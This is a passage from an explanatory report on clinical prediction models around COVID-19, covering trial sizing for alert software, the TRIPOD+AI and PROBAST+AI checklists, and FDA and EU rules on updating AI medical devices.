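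The New Jersey hospitals had enough patients to run their own trial. If the software had randomly withheld alerts for half of the high-risk patients, a trial of just under 5,000 such patients would have had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 23.1% to 19.8%. Randomising whole wards, so that staff do not treat neighbouring patients differently, would require more patients. Hospitals could run such a trial during an outbreak because the software already calculates the scores and the records already show who died.

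### Reporting tools and the rules on updating

Two tools now guide researchers who publish or judge prediction models. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, lists 27 items that a paper on a regression or machine learning model should report, including how the team chose its sample size and handled missing data. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, updates the checklist used for the *BMJ* review's ratings and has separate questions about how a team built a model and how it tested one.

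If researchers had followed TRIPOD+AI in 2020, outsiders could have tested many more models, because most of the new ones in that review were published without a usable equation. But complete reporting does not make a model accurate, and a bias rating depends on the reader's question. Patel and colleagues rated the Michigan test of the EDI at high risk of selection bias because it included only patients with COVID-19, but those were the right patients to study for a hospital deciding whether to use the index on COVID-19 patients.

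Regulators face a conflict between checking a model once and letting its owner keep it current. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a manufacturer to submit a plan for future changes along with its AI device. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. Other modifications may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

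Such a plan would work well for monthly recalibration but poorly for a new disease. In 2019, manufacturers could not have described the changes that COVID-19 would require, although they could have planned a general procedure for refitting a model after a sudden shift.

Broader FDA guidance on managing AI devices after release has been in draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for public comments on generative AI devices, including how to monitor them in use. Models that hospitals build for themselves do not fit easily into this system. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules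 for models from academic medical centres.

The European Union's AI Act treats planned changes similarly. Under the text adopted in 2024, a provider does not need a new assessment for changes that it fixed in advance and documented at the first one. But lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and have mainly given the EU more time. Until the high-risk rules apply, European hospitals depend on existing medical device law and their own checks.

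### Outbreaks in 2025 and 2026

No outbreak in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested silent running, drift monitoring or planned updates as COVID-19 would have. The 2025 measles outbreaks in the United States, for example, involved a well-known disease with an effective vaccine and did not fill intensive care units across the country. The evidence for these practices therefore comes from ordinary hospital care and from replaying the records of 2020. A replay is an easier test than a new outbreak, because the researchers already know when treatments changed and how each wave ended.
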